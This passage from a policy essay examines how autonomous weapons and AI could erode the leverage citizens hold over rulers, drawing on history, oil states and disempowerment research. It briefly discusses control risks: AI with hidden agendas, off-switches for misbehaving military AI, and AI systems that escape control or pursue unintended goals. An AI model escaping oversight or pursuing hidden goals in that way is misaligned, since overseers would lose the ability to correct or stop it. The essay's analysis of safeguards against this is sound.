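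But these people differ in how soon their refusal would take effect. A pilot can refuse while looking at the target. A mechanic who repairs a robot on Monday may not know that a commander will send it against a crowd on Friday, and a repair strike would take days or weeks to disable a fleet. That might be soon enough to affect a war, but it would be too slow to stop an attack like the one at Lyptsi, which lasted two hours at most. Programmers may finish their work years before anyone gives the order.

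As autonomy increases, refusal will depend more on the few people who can activate the weapons. Having so few people is not always a weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that five officials oversee an autonomous force and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing an illegal order.

| Rule for using the force | Chance that each official refuses | Chance that refusal stops the order |
|---|---|---|
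| Any one official can activate it | 20% | 0.03% |
| All five must approve | 20% | 67% |
| All five must approve, and the ruler picks loyalists | 2% | 10% |

Five people who can each veto an order can be a better check than thousands of soldiers, most of whom would have to refuse before the order failed. But a ruler can choose five loyal officials much more easily than five thousand loyal soldiers. The Chinese leadership had to replace a general and then relied on tens of thousands of others to obey, whereas a ruler with an autonomous force might only need to replace the general.

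US policy does not specify how many people must oversee autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander may satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon that then selects targets on its own. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive was written to prevent accidents and unlawful attacks in war, and it does little to protect the public from their own government. A president who wanted fewer people able to refuse orders could have the department rewrite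 it.

International rules may not fill this gap. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The talks are under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers armed conflicts but excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. Unless the drafters go beyond that scope, the rules will not apply when a government uses autonomous weapons against demonstrators, the situation in which soldiers' refusal has mattered most.

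### Does the power to refuse pass to companies?

Severini argues that the leverage soldiers lose will go to the companies that make the machines. Citizens can withhold the force a state depends on by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying. All three have occurred in Ukraine, and Severini calls them "solved problems" once robots do most of the fighting. But the state will still depend on the firms that design, update and run its weapons. Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for Ukrainian operations near Crimea is an early example of a supplier limiting what an army could do.

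A government could respond by nationalizing the firms. Severini doubts this would work, because the firms' value lies in their ability to keep innovating, and many of the staff would leave. This objection holds while the firms need those staff. If AI takes over weapons research too, as Forethought expects, a government could seize a firm without worrying about resignations.

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, tested Severini's argument. Anthropic would not allow the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic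 went to court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

The dispute supports part of Severini's argument. A company refused a government's terms on the use of force, as a soldier might. Severini notes that the military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran, so it could not easily do without the supplier it was punishing. But this also means that the dispute did not interrupt operations, whereas a mutiny would have. The government could also turn to other suppliers, as it had with Project Maven, a program to apply AI to military intelligence. Google left Maven in 2018 after employees protested, Palantir took over much of the work, and the program grew from a $70 million contract to one worth $1.5 billion.

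Companies may also use their leverage for their own benefit. Severini writes that during the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription needed to control drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd often have relatives and neighbors like the people in it, while a company's executives answer to its owners. Corporate vetoes would therefore benefit ordinary citizens only when their interests happened to match the company's, or when employees and the law could compel the executives to act.

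### Building refusal into the machines

Forethought proposes preserving some of the limits that human soldiers now place on power by training military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. Several independent groups would test the AI in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. The proposal is hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. An AI that always obeyed the president would offer no protection against him or her, but if it always obeyed a designated committee instead, the committee could use it to stage a coup.

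Other proposals divide control among people. Different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would still have to go through human subordinates to command a large force. Or a large force could act only after several people approved, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Either arrangement would preserve something like the unanimous vote in the table above, as long as the ruler could not appoint everyone who votes.

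Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several independent developers, so that one developer with a hidden agenda could not control the whole force. But this would weaken the companies' power to refuse, since a government with several suppliers can more easily drop one that objects. An emergency off-switch built separately from the AI could still stop the system if the AI misbehaved, but it would not restrain a head of state who alone controlled the switch.

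More tentatively, Forethought suggests an absolute ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Machines could still fight foreign armies, but a government would need human soldiers to deal with an uprising at home, and they might refuse, as the tsar's soldiers did in Petrograd. The ban would have to be built into the weapons as well as written into law, and the country would have to keep enough human soldiers to resist a leader who found a way around it.

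## Would rulers with machine armies still need citizens' cooperation?

A ruler who no longer needs citizens to fight may still need their cooperation for everything else a government does. An army can clear a street, but most government work happens where there are no soldiers. People file tax returns, register births, send their children to school and accept court rulings, and no state has enough soldiers to force them to do all of it.

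Even a government backed by overwhelming force may achieve little without its citizens' cooperation, as Norway's teachers showed in 1942. Vidkun Quisling, who led the government under German occupation, ordered them into a new union that would bring Nazi ideas into the schools. Most wrote letters refusing. The authorities arrested about 1,100 and sent hundreds to forced labor in the Arctic, but the rest held out. The German army could not teach their classes, and Quisling gave up the plan before the end of the year.

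### Obedience that rulers do not have to force

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation through history, the political scientist Margaret Levi explained why rulers want willing subjects. She assumed that rulers take as much revenue as they can, and asked why they so often bargain for it. She argued that collecting taxes by force alone costs too much, so rulers do better with quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but know that the state punishes the evaders it catches. People keep paying as long as they believe that the ruler will keep promises and that other taxpayers are paying too.

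Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people each owe $5,000 in tax, and that pursuing one evader costs $2,000. If 5% evade, pursuing them costs $1 billion. If the government loses people's trust and 60% evade, pursuing them costs $12 billion, almost a quarter of the tax due. A greedy ruler therefore has a reason to be fair. But if AI cut the cost of each pursuit to $50, pursuing the same 60% would cost only $300 million, less than the government spent when people trusted it.

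AI could also reduce the number of taxpayers whose cooperation matters. If most tax came from companies, as Drago and Laine expect, Levi's theory would still apply, but the ruler would bargain with those companies instead of with millions of workers.

Levi later extended the theory to military service in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997). She argued that people are more willing to serve when they think the government is fair and that others are doing their share. French-speaking Canadians, who had long-standing grievances against the federal government, resisted conscription in the First World War far more than English-speaking Canadians did. Machine soldiers would remove the need for citizens' consent to military service, but not the need for their cooperation in filing tax returns.

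### An administration that never disobeys

AI might take over bureaucratic work, such as tax collection, before robots can replace soldiers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies to watch their citizens. In East Germany, 1% of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. AI agents could do such work for whoever controls their training or instructions, and they would not leak documents or refuse illegal orders. This would require no advance in robotics, because the government already has police and soldiers to enforce its decisions.

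Barak imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, and thinks current models can already do much of the work. The agency's leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Even a well-behaved agent might comply, since it would handle one audit without knowing why someone had picked that taxpayer. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that the agency is targeting its leaders' enemies.

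The clerks and inspectors on whom rulers depend may be easier to replace than infantry, which weakens the objection that rulers would still need people's cooperation where it looked strongest. But Barak also notes that AI can expand oversight as easily as surveillance. An independent inspector with AI could check every audit for political bias, which no human staff could do. The inspector would need the legal power to open the files, though, and Barak warns that abuse is much harder to detect in classified work.

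### Peaceful uprisings and the soldiers who change sides

People can also withdraw their cooperation all at once, through strikes, boycotts and mass protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their stated goals 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

Unarmed uprisings have succeeded more often than the armed ones that Drago and Laine think drones could defeat. A ruler who put down every armed uprising would still face unarmed ones, and whether drones would help against those depends on why they succeed.

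Stephan and Chenoweth give two explanations. More people will join a campaign that doesn't require them to fight, and violence against unarmed people is more likely to backfire, whether by bringing out more protesters, provoking foreign sanctions or turning the government's own supporters against it. Soldiers and police are also more likely to change sides when the crowd is not trying to kill them. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a post on Peter Levine's blog about Stephan and Chenoweth's 2011 book, reports that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections by security forces. They issued corrected tables for the book in April 2026, so the exact share may have changed.

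In the Philippines in 1986, the defense minister and a senior general broke with President Ferdinand Marcos, crowds surrounded their bases to protect them, and troops refused to attack. Marcos fled within days. In Burma in 1988, the army stayed loyal, killed at least hundreds of protesters, and kept power. If machines had replaced the Philippine troops, the uprising might have ended as Burma's did.

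The 60% figure does not show how many campaigns would have failed without defections, because soldiers also abandon governments they expect to fall. Some movements have won while most of the security forces stayed loyal. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions made apartheid so costly that its leaders negotiated. An army of machines would not have stopped the strikes from damaging the economy, but AI that could do the strikers' jobs would have.

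Nonviolent campaigns have been losing more often, even without autonomous weapons. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Violent revolutions did worse, at 8%. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns also fell, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Chenoweth thinks the newer movements relied too much on street marches and that governments had learned to divide and outlast them.

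### Losing every kind of leverage at once

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, offers a broader reply to the objection that rulers would still need citizens' cooperation. States have served their people partly because they relied on them for labor, taxes and military service. AI could end all three kinds of reliance, whereas the end of the draft weakened only the last. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

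Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may live better than they do now, with excellent public services that they can no longer direct. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need to live. If a ruler with a machine army chose to be generous, citizens' disempowerment could be only relative.

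Kulveit and colleagues think rulers may lose control as well. Ministers who cannot understand the AI systems that write their laws and run their agencies might only sign what those systems prepare. Their position could resemble that of the British king, since officials still act in his name but he no longer decides what they do. But English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and the overthrow of James II, not only by gradually becoming ceremonial. Drago and Laine fear nearly the opposite, that a few people will keep control and stop needing everyone else.

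Critics have attacked the wider claim, that everyone could lose control, more than Drago and Laine's claim about ordinary citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could concentrate power among a few capital owners, executives and officials, and cites the intelligence curse as a description of that risk. But it finds little reason to think that these people would lose power too, unless the AI systems pursued unintended goals. A few dozen people might control the leading countries and AI companies, and they could see the danger coming. This is a serious objection to the wider claim, but it doesn't count against the danger to ordinary citizens.

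In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen goes further and expects checks and balances to last. He observes that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite against individuals. He argues that the rich don't collude much and that American and Chinese AI systems wouldn't either. He adds that people are copying advanced models cheaply, which should spread ownership. These are good reasons to doubt that machines will form a worldwide alliance, but they are less reassuring about armies. A general can use an army without forming a cartel, and building a fleet of armed robots costs much more than copying a model.

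Other critics ask how well the theory describes present institutions. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay, argues that the theory assumes governments already respond to people well enough to correct their mistakes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) complains that such scenarios add society to the usual story about technology without working out how society operates. This second complaint also applies to Drago and Laine, who say that a state with strong AI could do without its people but don't explain how its officials, companies and courts would behave during the transition.

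### What oil states show

Oil states come closest to a test of what rulers do when they need little from their citizens. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Yet their death rates among young children diverged enormously.

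| Deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

The rate fell by 94% in Oman and 59% in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI models, lists Oman as one of the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with these figures, and it shows how easily the comparison with oil can lead to exaggeration.

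Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar that aimed to overthrow them, and Sultan Qaboos spent oil money on clinics and schools to win people over. In a wider statistical test, Eibl and Hertog found that rebellions led to better welfare only in oil-rich countries where the rebels wanted to take over the central government.

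Qaboos defeated the rebels with British officers, Iranian troops and soldiers recruited from Baluchistan. He had hired much of the force he needed, as a future ruler might buy machines, but he still thought it worth paying to keep his subjects content.

Norway did well for a different reason. It had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. But only about 30% of Norway's government revenue comes from oil. The state still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so we can't tell from Norway how a democracy would behave if it didn't need them.

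Some researchers doubt that the political resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had mistaken long-standing differences between countries for effects of oil. They followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalyzed the data and found that oil helped autocrats resist democracy only after governments nationalized the industry, mostly in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies took much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, the curse depends on whether rulers control the income, and AI would free a government from its citizens only once the government could tax or seize the profits from AI.

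### Would fear of revolt still protect people?

Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that the fear of revolt behind Oman's welfare state will protect people from AI. One is that the ruler still has an incentive to neglect people. But Drago and Laine's theory implies that a ruler who expects neglect to cause a revolt also has an incentive to prevent the revolt. The objection therefore shows only that the protection ends when the threat of revolt does.

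Under the intelligence-curse argument, a regime would also return to repression once it had bought off its opponents. Oman doesn't fit this well. The Dhofar rebellion was over by 1976, but child deaths kept falling for more than 30 years. When protests broke out in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new jobs. Saudi Arabia fits somewhat better, since it cut public employees' allowances in 2016 after the oil price fell, but it restored them within seven months amid public discontent. Both governments could take benefits back, but they still worried about how people would react.

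Drago and Laine's third reason, that AI surveillance and drones will make revolt hopeless, matters most. Surveillance alone did not save East Germany's government. The Stasi knew that protesters would gather in Leipzig on October 9, 1989, and the government had troops and police ready. About 70,000 people marched, local officials held their forces back, and the regime lost control within weeks. Machines that fired on command could have helped the regime more than better information.

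An army of machines would have no ties to protesters, and Bahrain shows what can happen when human security forces have few. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia, while the Sunni monarchy has recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad. In 2011 the monarchy crushed a mass protest movement after Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government. Chenoweth counts the movement as one of very few campaigns to fail after mobilizing more than 3.5% of the population.

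Drago and Laine draw their prediction of a stronger state from *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), in which Bullock, Hammond and Krier warn of a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control its people. But Bullock and colleagues consider it just as possible that AI will strengthen private groups until the state loses its legitimacy, which they call an "absent Leviathan". Drago and Laine leave out this second danger. A weak state might have more to fear from revolt, though the groups that gained power would not necessarily treat ordinary people any better.

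### Votes, courts and cheap generosity

Voters and judges might keep control of the machines in countries that have strong democracies when AI arrives. The evidence from oil discoveries and the survival of democracy after the draft ended both support this hope. But elections work only if losing leaders leave, and courts rely on others to enforce their rulings. In 1957, Black students could attend Central High School in Little Rock safely only after President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to enforce a federal court's order. A president with an autonomous force could enforce such rulings more easily, or ignore them with less risk that anyone in uniform would object.

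Drago and Laine warn that an executive with AI could also act so much faster than courts and legislatures that it would become the only effective branch of government. For example, a judge might not rule against an operation until a month later, when it would be too late to control it.

Perhaps people will not need leverage because treating them well will cost only a small share of a much larger economy. Suppose a comfortable life costs $20,000 a year. For a country of 100 million people, that is $2 trillion, or 40% of a $5 trillion economy. If AI expanded the economy to $200 trillion, the same $2 trillion would be 1%, and even a ruler who cared very little about other people might pay it.

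Drago and Laine accept that abundance could leave people safe and comfortable despite great inequality. But they argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit, and that nobody should trust an arrangement in which they have no power. American policy gives their doubt some support. In 2021 Congress expanded the child tax credit at a cost of about $100 billion, less than half of 1% of national output. Child poverty fell to 5.2% by the Census Bureau's broader measure. Congress let the expansion expire even though the country could afford it and the parents could vote. Other pandemic aid ended too, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

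Generosity that costs the giver little is still a real possibility, especially if many people or governments can provide it and only a few have to agree. It would protect people from absolute disempowerment but not from relative disempowerment, because people who depended on a ruler's goodwill could do little if it ended.

### Drago and Laine's remedies

Drago and Laine want to keep people from depending on goodwill. Their program has three parts:

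- **Avert:** Build defenses against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, so that governments have less reason to centralize AI in the name of safety.
- **Diffuse:** Develop AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, give each person AI agents that reflect his or her own judgment and earn money on that person's behalf, so that the state still taxes people.
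- **Democratize:** Pass campaign finance and anti-corruption reforms, speed up courts and legislatures, and use AI to tell officials what citizens want and to track what the government does.

Most of this would preserve people's economic value or improve the institutions that represent them. Drago and Laine give armed force little attention. They say in one sentence that physical security may matter more in a world of cheap lethal drones, and they mention that AI auditors could help verify arms-control treaties. They do not propose rules for who may command an autonomous force or which orders it should refuse. Citizens with profitable AI agents would have money, and the state would have a reason to value them, but these citizens would still rely on whoever commanded that force to protect their property.

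Forethought's proposals to divide command and train military AI to refuse illegal orders fill part of this gap. Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to tax AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. Limits on autonomous forces also need to be adopted early, because a ruler who already commands such a force has little reason to accept them.
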